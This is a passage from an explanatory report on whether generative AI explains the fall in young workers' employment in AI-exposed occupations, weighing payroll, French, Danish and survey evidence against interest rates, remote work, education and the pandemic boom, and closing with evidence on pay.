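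Young workers' employment does seem to have dropped initially. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker used the government's tax-based records, which cover nearly all employers, whereas ADP's data overrepresent its larger clients. The tax-based records don't list occupations, so Tucker compared combinations of industry and state, such as banking in Ohio. In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. The pattern held in most sectors, although a few sectors dominate the most exposed fifth.

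Among the evidence on young workers, the hiring data come closest to showing a sudden change. Hires in the most exposed group fell immediately after the release and stayed lower. Tucker also compared young workers with older workers in the same industries. At the time of the release, young workers' job gains at growing firms broke downward, as did their "backfill" hires, which replace people who have left.

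This looks like an abrupt change in hiring that produced a gradual decline in employment. But the change in hiring came very early. In the Census Bureau's survey, only 3.7% of firms were using AI in the fall of 2023, almost a year after the drop, so few employers can have replaced beginners with AI by then. Some may have stopped recruiting because they expected AI to do the work later, or something else may have changed around the same time. Tucker also finds signs that trends for young workers had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

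The two studies are consistent if hiring dropped around the end of 2022 and then kept weakening. Tucker's results end in the second quarter of 2025, so they cannot confirm the further widening in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), summarizing the August revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, write that they do not know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilize or reverse. They now update the main results every month on a public dashboard, so a sudden change should show up within weeks.

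### A step between occupations

The gap has widened smoothly over time but does not increase smoothly with exposure. For each fifth of occupations, ranked by exposure, the table shows the change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026 minus the change in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points. It covers firms that ADP has tracked since 2018.

| Exposure of occupation | Ages 22–25 | Ages 26–30 | Ages 35–40 |
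|---|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | +3.9 | +4.0 | +5.0 |
| Third fifth | −1.3 | +2.5 | +5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | −14.5 | −6.4 | +0.3 |
| Most exposed fifth | −17.9 | −4.8 | +0.1 |

Employment for the youngest group is similar in the first, second and third fifths. It is 13 points lower in the fourth fifth than in the third, and only another 3 points lower in the last. Workers aged 26 to 30 show a smaller drop between the third and fourth fifths.

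The estimates for the youngest group favor a step, but they do not exclude a steady slope. Each has a standard error of about 4 points, so the true value could be 8 points higher or lower. A straight line that falls 5.4 points from each fifth to the next passes within 5 points of all five values, counting the least exposed fifth as zero. The fifths also only rank occupations by exposure, so if exposure scores rise sharply between the third and fourth fifths, employment could decline in proportion to exposure and still show a step in this table.

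Even if the step is real, it compares different occupations on one date, whereas a threshold in time is a change in the same occupation between dates. The same table would result if every occupation in the top two fifths had lost a little under half a point of young employment each month since late 2022, or if each had lost most of its 15 to 18 points within one quarter, with those quarters scattered over three and a half years. In both cases, combined employment in the top two fifths would decline smoothly.

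It is at least plausible that the most exposed fifth of occupations includes some that have crossed a threshold and some that have not. About 30% of these occupations had more young workers in June 2026 than in November 2022, compared with about 60% in the least exposed fifth. If all the most exposed occupations had crossed the same threshold, far fewer of them should have gained young workers.

The middle fifth of occupations by exposure offers a better test. If employers stop hiring beginners once AI can do some fixed share of the work, the step should move down the ranking as AI improves and more occupations reach that share. The middle fifth would be next, but it has not moved much so far. In mid-2026 it stood 1 point below the least exposed fifth, after more than three years in which AI improved greatly. This is some evidence that the step separates two kinds of job, such as office work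 and hands-on work, rather than marking a moving limit of AI's ability. However, employers may be slow to react, and a sustained fall in the middle fifth would be a reason to change that view.

### Fewer hires, and fewer departures too

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure hires and separations to find out whether the gap among young workers came from less hiring or from more departures. They count a hire whenever a worker appears at a firm where she did not work the month before, and a separation whenever a worker disappears from a firm. They add up each over a year and divide by headcount at the start of that year.

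Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022, at all ages and levels of exposure, which economists call a "low hire, low fire" labor market. Among young workers, the drop in separations was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. If firms were dismissing young people because of AI, separations in exposed occupations should have risen or fallen less. The gap in young workers' employment came from hiring, which declined more in exposed occupations. Changes in how many workers switched occupations or aged out of the group were too small to matter.

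The one piece of evidence for dismissals is a 2026 study by the California Policy Lab, which the Stanford economists cite. Using the state's unemployment insurance claims, the lab found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, though it calls the evidence only suggestive.

Hiring can fall even if firms want as many workers as before, because employers have fewer vacancies to fill when fewer people leave. Young people looking for a first job lose the most. Fewer departures cannot fully explain the drop in hiring in the US payroll data, since the number of young workers in exposed jobs fell by 11%.

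In France it explains much more. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues examined official records of hires and contract endings from January 2019 to March 2026 in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026. They sorted more than 1,500 occupations by exposure with a method much like the American one, using a language model to rate how well AI could do each occupation's tasks, given the expertise, physical presence and human contact they require. The most exposed occupations include translators, journalists and word-processing operators, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*.

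Among people aged 21 to 29, hires on permanent contracts (the standard French contract with no end date) fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) also reports that this 20.8-point gap narrows with age. The most exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on these contracts.

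The French gap of 21 points happens to match the American one, but the American figure compares how many young people have jobs, while the French figure compares how many start one each year. French contract endings also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least. If an exposed occupation and a less exposed one each used to have 100 hires and 100 endings a year, the exposed one would now have about 72 hires and 77 endings, a net loss of five young workers a year. The less exposed one would have 92.5 hires and 94 endings, a net loss of 1.5. In the exposed occupation, the 23 fewer endings would offset more than four fifths of the 28 missing hires.

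French economists found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Total employment covers all staff, so this result could hide small losses among young workers. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that about two thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026, but that only 31% of those users had already seen productivity gains. Many firms may not yet have saved enough time to need fewer people, which could explain why total employment did not differ significantly.

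In both countries, beginners are finding it harder to get hired, and people who already have jobs are staying in them. In such a market, a fall in demand for labor stays hidden for some time, because firms respond by not advertising jobs they otherwise would have. Later layoffs also become more likely if demand falls faster than people leave, because with fewer voluntary departures, a firm that needs to lose 20% of its staff takes longer to do so by attrition and has more reason to dismiss people.

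### Handing tasks over and getting help

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also took three measures of AI use in each occupation from the Anthropic Economic Index: how many Claude conversations relate to the occupation, what share of those conversations automate work, and what share assist with it. The measures tend to rise together, so the economists put all three in one regression to separate their effects.

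For each kind of use, the table shows the percentage-point change in employment associated with a difference of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), with the other two measures held constant.

| Age | More automating use | More assisting use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
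| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

AI use that automates work is associated with large losses for the youngest workers. These losses are smaller at each older age and statistically clear only for people under 31. Use that assists workers is associated with small gains, which are clear only for people over 40. Once the regression includes both kinds of use, the total amount of use makes little difference for the young.

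Anthropic's reports show that the balance between automating and assisting use shifts from one release of the index to the next. The result for young workers still holds when three later releases replace the first, with an estimate of −8.4 instead of −9.8 for ages 22 to 25. The gains from assisting use among workers over 40 also remain. For younger workers, the estimates for assisting use are too close to zero in both sets of releases to show any effect.

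The most natural reading is that employers need fewer beginners where AI completes the tasks beginners used to do. The reverse is also possible. A senior analyst whose firm has stopped hiring juniors may give first drafts to Claude instead, and those conversations count as automating. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by comparing occupations. Nor can they see what happens within an occupation when AI use shifts from assisting to automating, the change that would precede a threshold. To see that, they would have to track both AI use and the hiring of young workers in the same occupations from month to month.

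Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that young workers are affected and older workers are not partly because AI is good at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and manuals, and worse at tacit knowledge, which they gain from practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. To test the idea, they had an AI model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much they rely on each kind of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge.

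The finding for older workers persists when the economists compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, but the finding for young workers does not, because jobs that depend on textbook knowledge are mostly graduate jobs. The explanation is reasonable, but for young workers these data can't distinguish it from a general slump in graduate jobs.

### Firms that adopt AI

ADP removes client names from the data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot tell which firms use AI. Other economists have compared firms that use AI with firms that don't.

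In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used online résumés and job postings covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, the number of junior employees at adopting firms fell relative to other firms, while the number of senior employees kept rising. As in the payroll data, the fall came from reduced hiring, not more departures.

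Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is closer to the comparison economists would like, and it avoids using an exposure score as a stand-in for use. But firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company that advertises for AI specialists may be a technology firm that hired too many juniors in 2021 and would have cut back in 2023 anyway. Job postings also miss firms that only buy subscriptions. Those firms are counted as non-adopters, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

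Matthew Baird, an economist at LinkedIn, and his co-authors found that heavy adoption of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, raised a firm's chance of hiring a software engineer in a given month by about three percentage points. They matched firms' use of Copilot with the LinkedIn profiles of the firms' staff.

Baird's result conflicts less with the payroll data than it seems to. Copilot at that time helped programmers write code but did not take over whole tasks, and employment in the payroll data is also flat or rising where AI assists workers. A firm can become more likely to hire at least one engineer without hiring more junior engineers. Firms that plan to expand their software teams have good reason to buy coding tools, so the hiring may have caused the adoption. The agents of 2026, which complete programming tasks without supervision, could have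 a different effect from a tool that suggests the next line. Baird's result is mainly a reason not to assume that every kind of AI reduces hiring.

Evidence from other countries leans toward young workers losing ground. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) compared how firms in the United States and the European Union divided jobs among levels of seniority. In both, early-career employment shrank after 2022, especially in the more exposed groups. Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found in *Tendances de l’emploi au Canada à l’ère de l’intelligence artificielle générative* that the number of programming jobs in Canada grew for people aged 30 to 49 and stagnated for those under 30, which is milder than the American decline.

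### Call centers

Customer service is one of the occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues examine separately, because AI chatbots can already handle many of its calls and messages. It is also the work that an employer could most easily switch entirely to AI in one weekend, as telephone companies did with dial service.

Worldwide call-center employment has fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023, after more than ten years of growth, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. The decline started in rich countries, at about the time AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the people who leave call centers for another job end up in other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

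A fall of 5.3% in under three years is about 2% a year. After a decade of growth, this is a kink in the trend, not a sudden drop in level. The loss compared with continued growth is larger than 5.3%, but its size depends on how fast the industry would have grown, which nobody can observe.

The Philippines, one of the largest centers of the industry, seems to have avoided a decline so far. Its industry association says contact-center and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to a November 2026 article in The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* The two numbers don't necessarily conflict. The association counts back-office work as well as calls, and companies in rich countries may be moving some calls to cheaper places while they automate others.

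Neither number gives workers' ages, so the call-center data don't show whether beginners are the ones losing out. They also don't show whether individual employers switch abruptly. If a company replaced all 1,000 of its agents in one weekend, a worldwide total of millions would barely change. Researchers would need monthly headcounts for each call center to see such switches and whether they are becoming more frequent.

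## Whether AI explains the fall in young workers' jobs

Employers in AI-exposed occupations had reasons unrelated to AI to hire fewer beginners after 2022. Interest rates had risen steeply, the pandemic hiring boom was ending, many experienced staff now worked from home, and the market for graduates was weak. If these changes affected exposed occupations more than others, young people's employment in them would have fallen relative to other occupations even without AI.

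Brynjolfsson and colleagues test most of these explanations the same way. They start with the 17.9-point gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. They then compare only occupations that are alike in some other respect, such as their share of college graduates, and check how much of the gap remains. If most of it disappears, the other factor may be the cause; otherwise, the cause could be AI or something nobody has measured.

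### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, which sells AI, argue that the rate increases explain the fall in young workers' jobs better than AI does. Job postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in that fifth are in information, finance or professional services, where the two economists expect borrowing costs and uncertainty to matter most, compared with less than 2% of workers in the least exposed fifth. They also note that almost half of the drop among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI began selling a version of ChatGPT for companies.

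Iscenko and Curto Millet use ageing to explain why only young workers' employment fell, even though higher interest rates should reduce hiring at all ages. Suppose an occupation employs 100 people of each age from 22 to 65, nobody quits, and employers hire nobody for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 to 300 because 100 people turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. The group aged 26 to 30 stays at 500 because it gains those 100 people and loses 100 who turn 31. A general hiring freeze can therefore look like a 25% loss among beginners alone.

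In AI-exposed occupations, job postings for junior and senior roles fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022. If employers were replacing beginners with AI, junior postings should have fallen more than senior ones.

But a freeze cannot easily explain why the gap kept growing. If employers in the example resume normal hiring after the first year, the young group stays at 300 for three years and returns to 400 in the fourth, when the missing people would have turned 26. If hiring stays low, the shortfall stops growing after about four years. The actual shortfall was still growing in the year to June 2026, after interest rates had stabilized and begun to fall.

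At Iscenko and Curto Millet's suggestion, the Stanford economists compared occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates, using estimates by Gregor Zens and colleagues of how much employment in each occupation responds to rates. The gap barely changed, from 17.9 points to 17.8. According to the estimates, AI-exposed occupations are less sensitive than others on average, because construction and similar work responds strongly. However, the estimates use data from before 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries and do not separate workers by age, so they may understate how much the 2022 rate increases affected young office workers.

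Meng and Chen report that Tucker, using government records by industry, attributes up to a quarter of the 12% decline among young workers, or about three percentage points, to monetary policy.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest statistical case for interest rates as the explanation. It uses monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each of 22 broad occupation groups are to be claiming benefits. The risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in occupations exposed to AI. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. A regression that ignores interest rates shows a large effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release. The effect is no longer statistically significant when the regression allows exposed occupations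 to respond differently to the Federal Reserve's rate.

Benefit claims are weaker evidence about beginners than about workers in general, because they leave out most graduates who have never had a job. Interest rates also rose in the months around ChatGPT's release and then stayed high, so it is hard to separate their effect from AI's in a regression.

Sweden offers a similar test because its central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. A 2026 ProMarket article reports little evidence that ChatGPT affected job postings, based on every advertisement on the public employment service's website.

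Interest rates are a good explanation for the drop in hiring during 2022, when few firms were using generative AI, but they explain the gap's continued widening since then much less well.

### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Some exposed occupations may have lost young workers because they had hired too many. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and a peak in mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that about 13 of those points reversed the earlier gain, and the other 17 took it below its 2018–19 level.

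The boom alone does not seem to explain the decline, which continued for more than three years after the exposed occupations returned to their old position around November 2022. Exposed employment at ages 26 to 30 has also fallen about 5 points since late 2022. This weakens the explanation that employers overcorrected, for example by hiring fewer beginners because they still had too many people from 2021. Those extra workers would now mostly be in their late twenties, so employment in that age group should have held up better.

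The decline did not speed up overall after ChatGPT's release, which is harder to reconcile with a sudden effect of AI. The exposed occupations lost 13 points in the roughly 29 months before the release, or 0.45 points a month, and 17 points in the 43 months after it, or 0.40 points a month. These averages are based on rounded figures and could hide shorter swings. Either AI replaced the end of the boom as the cause and happened to produce about the same rate of decline, or some slower change was already under way.

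Technology companies, which hired especially heavily during the pandemic, do not account for the gap. In the payroll sample that starts in 2021, the gap is 19.3 points for all occupations, 19.0 without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms. These figures also make a change in US tax law an unlikely main cause. Since 2022, companies have had to spread the tax deduction for research costs, including software developers' pay, over five years. Frank and colleagues suggest that this may have discouraged hiring, but it should have mattered most in the firms and occupations that the Stanford economists removed.

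### Remote work

Beginners need more supervision than experienced workers, and they are harder to supervise and teach when they work remotely. Remote work also lets a firm recruit experienced people from farther away, so it has less need to train beginners.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this explanation on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They measured each occupation's exposure to remote work as the share of its 2021–22 postings that offered at least one remote day a week. Occupations with high exposure to remote work also tend to have high exposure to AI (rank correlation 0.77). Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both measures, and electricians and janitors near the bottom.

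Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a fall in the junior share of new hires after 2022 when tested separately. When Lambert and Schindler put both in the same regression, the remote-work effect remained and most of the AI effect disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ran the same regression on their payroll data and got the opposite result. The table shows the change in the junior share, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure. Lambert and Schindler's figures compare 2023–25 with earlier years, and the payroll figures compare 2025 with 2019.

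| | Each exposure on its own | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Schindler: AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Lambert and Schindler: remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Payroll data: AI | −1.06 | −1.52 |
| Payroll data: remote work | −0.32 | +0.59 |

Differences between the data sets could explain the disagreement. Lambert and Schindler took their hires mainly from online professional profiles and defined a junior hire mostly by job title and previous experience. The Stanford economists used payroll records and defined a junior hire by age. A 35-year-old who changes careers and takes an entry-level job can count as junior in the first data set but not in the second.

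Neither result is secure enough to settle the question. The measures of exposure to AI and to remote work are so similar that the regression depends on the minority of occupations where they differ, such as receptionists, whose work is exposed to AI but mostly not remote. Lambert and Schindler ran simulations in which AI was the true cause but its exposure score was very inaccurate, and the regression wrongly pointed to remote work in less than 5% of them. Random error in the score is therefore unlikely to explain the regression result, but the simulations don't show why the payroll data disagree. The payroll result also has a weakness. It already shows an AI effect of −0.59 in 2018 compared with 2019, so something other than generative AI was changing the junior share in exposed occupations.

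Accounting for remote work changes the gap in young workers' employment less than it changes the junior share of hires. When the Stanford economists compare occupations with similar amounts of remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap falls from 17.9 points to 15.2. Among jobs that people cannot do from home, young workers' employment also grew more slowly in exposed occupations, such as bank teller and file clerk, than in less exposed ones.

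Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that offered remote work in 2021–22 later reduced the junior share of their hiring by roughly 1 to 1.3 percentage points more than other firms with similar occupations. This tests the effect of remote work more directly than an exposure score does. They could not run an equivalent test for AI because they had no comparable measure of which firms used it. They say their results do not rule out strong effects of AI on jobs.

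The economist David Deming's newsletter essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* combines the remote-work and AI explanations. He argues that remote work came first, made training more expensive and moved office routines into shared documents, chat threads and customer tickets. AI could then take over tasks that used to exist only as conversations between colleagues. The timing partly supports him. In Lambert and Schindler's data, the junior share of new hires was about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, and later 8 to 11 points below. If Deming is right, dividing the gap between remote work and AI makes little sense, because AI would have had less effect in offices that never went remote.

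### Education

Education changes the gap more than any other factor. When the Stanford economists compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap among young workers falls from about 18 points to 9 and is only marginally significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6 and is not significant.

This result is hard to interpret because education could be either a rival explanation or part of how AI affects hiring. If AI leads employers to hire fewer beginners in jobs that depend on textbook knowledge, which are mostly graduate jobs, then comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates would remove part of AI's own effect. But if employers hired fewer recent graduates because school closures in the pandemic left them less prepared, the same comparison would correctly remove a loss that AI did not cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore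 treat the two estimates as a range.

Jobs that need no degree provide a better test, because a problem with graduates should not affect them. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers still fell in the most exposed group and rose in the least exposed, and the gap extends to workers up to age 30. An update to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) shows a similar pattern when occupations are ranked by how much their exposure grew as AI improved. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by an average of about 9% in the top quarter of occupations and rose by 3% in the bottom quarter. The gap was wider among young workers without a bachelor's degree, whose numbers fell by about 15% in the top quarter and rose by 2% in the bottom quarter, so a slump among graduates cannot explain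 it.

In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, by contrast, employment of young workers fell whether or not the work was highly exposed to AI, with only small differences between more and less exposed occupations. Frank and colleagues find a similar pattern in more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. The graduates of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had, and this decline began months before ChatGPT's release. They also took a smaller share of well-paid jobs overall, which suggests a weak market for graduates of all kinds.

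Frank and colleagues also used course syllabi to estimate how far each graduate's education covered skills that AI can supply. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of these skills found their first jobs slightly faster, the opposite of what one would expect if AI had made their training worthless. But the syllabi date from 2017 or earlier, and students choose their courses, so the finding is only weak evidence against AI as the cause of the fall in young workers' jobs.

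### Earlier recessions

Young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs also fell relative to other jobs during the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and the years after them, and the declines were similar to the recent one. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, applied today's exposure classes to those earlier periods. They measured how far young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs fell behind other jobs, then subtracted the same difference for older workers.

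A relative decline in employment among young workers in exposed jobs also happened before this kind of AI existed, so it is not a distinctive sign of AI. Employers have long protected entry-level office workers less than experienced ones when cutting back.

But in the earlier declines, employment in exposed jobs fell for both age groups, though further for the young. In the recent one, it has continued to rise among older workers, at least in the point estimates. This is closer to what one would expect if AI could do beginners' tasks but not those of their seniors, or if firms found it harder to train people remotely. An ordinary slump would not be expected to produce this pattern.

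### When the gap appeared and where

The timing of the decline also weakens the case that AI caused it. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the Stanford economists acknowledged that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 when they compare young workers within the same firm. They concluded that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline.

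A gap can become statistically significant long after it starts to open. Suppose it grows by 0.4 points a month from November 2022 and the standard error is 4 points. The gap would take 20 months to reach 8 points, the usual threshold of two standard errors, so economists would first detect it in July 2024. A gap first detected in 2024 is therefore consistent with a slow effect that began in 2022 as well as one that began in 2024. It is harder to reconcile with a large, immediate cut in every firm's demand for beginners.

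If AI caused the later decline, young workers' employment should fall most in workplaces that use it. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about AI use to official employment records. Early-career employment has fallen there too, but according to Meng and Chen, the decline in Humlum and Vestergaard's 2026 update is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage employees to use AI. This is direct evidence against AI as the main cause in Denmark. It is less informative about jobs that employers automate without involving their staff, because encouraging people to use chatbots is different from handing their tasks to software.

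### Why comparing firms does not settle it

Because firms choose whether to adopt AI, adopters may differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring. Lambert and Schindler's comparison of firms that offered remote work has the same weakness, since a firm that offered it in 2021 may also have been hiring too fast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention two further problems in a note: firms may act before they adopt AI, and one firm's adoption can affect workers at another.

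Comparing companies that use AI with those that don't can miss jobs lost to AI. Suppose two call-center companies each have 100 junior staff, and one buys an AI system, lowers its prices and wins customers from the other. The first company cuts its junior staff to 90, and the second, having lost business, cuts to 85. The comparison would suggest that AI added five junior jobs at the first company, although it eliminated 25 across the two. Suppose instead that both companies stop replacing juniors who leave because they expect AI to handle most calls within two years. Both shrink to 90 junior staff, though only one has bought the system, so the comparison would show no effect.

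For these reasons, neither the Danish result nor the American finding that adopters hired fewer juniors is decisive. Frank and colleagues note that in the American study, junior employment began to flatten relative to senior employment in mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release. Researchers would learn more by following the same firms before and after a change in AI's price or availability that the firms did not choose.

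### How much of the gap each explanation can claim

The table shows how much of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths remains when the Stanford economists compare similar occupations.

| Occupations similar in | Gap remaining (percentage points) | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | – |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | Less than 1% |
| Amount of remote work | 15.2 | 15% |
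| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | 49% |
| All three | 8.0 | 55% |

These percentages describe how much the factors overlap with AI exposure, not how much each one caused. The 8-point gap in the last row has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from a 19-point gap to a 3-point advantage for exposed occupations. These data therefore cannot rule out that AI had no effect, or that its effect was as large as the original gap.

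The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole than in the payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, it grew by 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The survey's increase is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources are similar for professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ most for education, health care and public administration. In the survey, young workers' employment in those industries grew faster in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, while in the payroll data it grew more slowly. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents explains part of the difference. The finding is much firmer for office industries than for the whole economy.

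On this evidence, other explanations can account for most of the drop in hiring around 2022 and perhaps half of the gap that has opened since. AI's share of the payroll gap could be as much as 15 points if education is mainly a channel for AI's effects, or around 8 if education is a separate cause, but either figure would also include the effects of anything the economists did not measure. The best reason to think AI contributed is that jobs for young workers fell most where people use AI to complete tasks rather than for help. Interest rates, remote work and weaker schooling do not obviously explain that difference.

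The rival explanations also predict different patterns of decline. A rise in interest rates should cause an abrupt drop in hiring and then a recovery as rates fall. A correction after a boom should stop once employment returns to normal. Remote work spread quickly in 2020 and then persisted, so it could have caused a lasting drop in hiring, but the shortfall should largely have stopped growing by the end of 2026. Weaker schooling should cause a slower change, because people who turned 22 in 2026 were about 16 when schools closed, and those who were younger then have yet to reach the labor market.

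Of these, only weaker schooling would readily produce a gap that is still widening steadily in 2026. Gradual displacement by AI would produce the same pattern. None of the four would cause a new, abrupt drop in young workers' jobs now, unless interest rates rose sharply again. Such a drop while rates and total employment were stable would be much better evidence of a threshold effect of AI than anything in the data so far. In a recession, the same drop would be ambiguous, since young workers in exposed jobs also fell behind after 2001 and 2008.

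## Pay within occupations and on freelance platforms

Employers who need less labor can pay less instead of hiring fewer people. Pay might fall before jobs disappear, as the model of all-AI firms predicts, and would then be an earlier warning than employment. Pay data may also show changes that headcounts miss, because AI could help some people in an occupation while making others easier to replace.

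### Measuring pay gaps

The simplest measure of pay inequality within an occupation is the 90/10 ratio. Economists rank everyone by pay, then divide the pay of the person 90% of the way up by that of the person 10% of the way up. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims staff: 20 beginners who earn $20 an hour, 60 experienced handlers who earn $30 and 20 seniors who earn $48. The tenth person from the bottom earns $20 and the ninetieth earns $48, so the ratio is 2.4.

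Economists also use the variance, the average squared distance from average pay, because it splits exactly into inequality within occupations and inequality between them:

total variance = average variance within occupations + variance of occupations' average pay,

where larger occupations count for more. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of pay, so that a 10% difference counts equally for high and low earners, but dollars make the arithmetic easier. Suppose three office assistants earn $20, $30 and $40 an hour, and three accountants earn $40, $50 and $60. The variance within each occupation is 66.7. The two occupations' averages, $30 and $50, each lie $10 from the overall average, so the variance between them is 100. The total is 166.7, of which 40% lies within occupations.

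Now suppose AI raises the lowest-paid assistant to $28 and lowers the highest-paid to $32. The assistants' average pay is still $30, but the variance falls from 66.7 to 2.7. Most studies compare average pay in exposed and less exposed occupations, so they would find no change.

### What theory predicts

In 2025 the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argued that automation can raise or lower an occupation's pay, depending on which tasks it removes. For example, a tax preparer might spend half the day typing in figures, which most people could do, and half advising on deductions, which takes training. If AI does the typing, only trained people can do the remaining work, and each can serve twice as many clients, so pay rises and the number of preparers falls unless demand doubles. If AI gives the advice instead, almost anyone can do the job, so pay falls, and employment may grow because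 the service is cheaper and more people can provide it.

According to Freund and Mann (2025) in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Autor and Thompson used this idea to explain why automating routine tasks often raised pay in the occupations that relied on them most, even as jobs there declined. Rising pay in a shrinking occupation is therefore not evidence that automation has left it unaffected.

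AI could also narrow the pay gap between beginners and experienced staff, if pay follows output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents solved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and novices gained the most. If a novice solved two problems an hour and a veteran three, for example, raising only the novice's output by a third would shrink the veteran's lead from 50% to about 12%.

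Althoff and Reichardt (2026) built this effect, which they call simplification, into a model of the whole labor market in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. With moderate AI progress, the model's 90/10 pay ratio for all workers falls by 24% and average pay rises by 28%. With the cost of adopting AI included, which is highest for less skilled workers, the ratio falls by 15% and average pay rises by only 0.3%. These are predictions about inequality across the economy, and much of the change comes from people moving into occupations that used to be closed to them.

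Easier entry also pushes down pay for people already in an occupation, because their skills become less scarce as more people can do the work. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe this effect as competing with productivity, which pushes pay up.

Freund and Mann show why pay could also diverge among people with the same job title. If AI takes over document processing, a lawyer who specialized in it loses her advantage, while a colleague who is better with clients can spend more time with them. In their projections, average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, but largely because different people end up doing the work. Many of those who excelled at the automated tasks leave for other occupations and lose pay.

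### Little change in average pay

In their Stanford payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in inflation-adjusted base salary trends by age or AI exposure. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew more slowly in exposed occupations for both young and older workers. Young hires' starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure, while older hires' starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed occupations. All these differences are small compared with the gap of roughly 20 points in young workers' employment.

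Software developers are a partial exception. After ChatGPT's release, pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, although the difference has since narrowed. The Stanford economists suggest that firms may have cut back mainly on lower-paid engineers, which would increase average pay even if no individual engineer earned more.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average. They estimated that only 3% to 7% of the savings was passed on to workers as higher pay. That implies a raise of about 0.1% to 0.2%, or $54 to $126 a year on a salary of $60,000.

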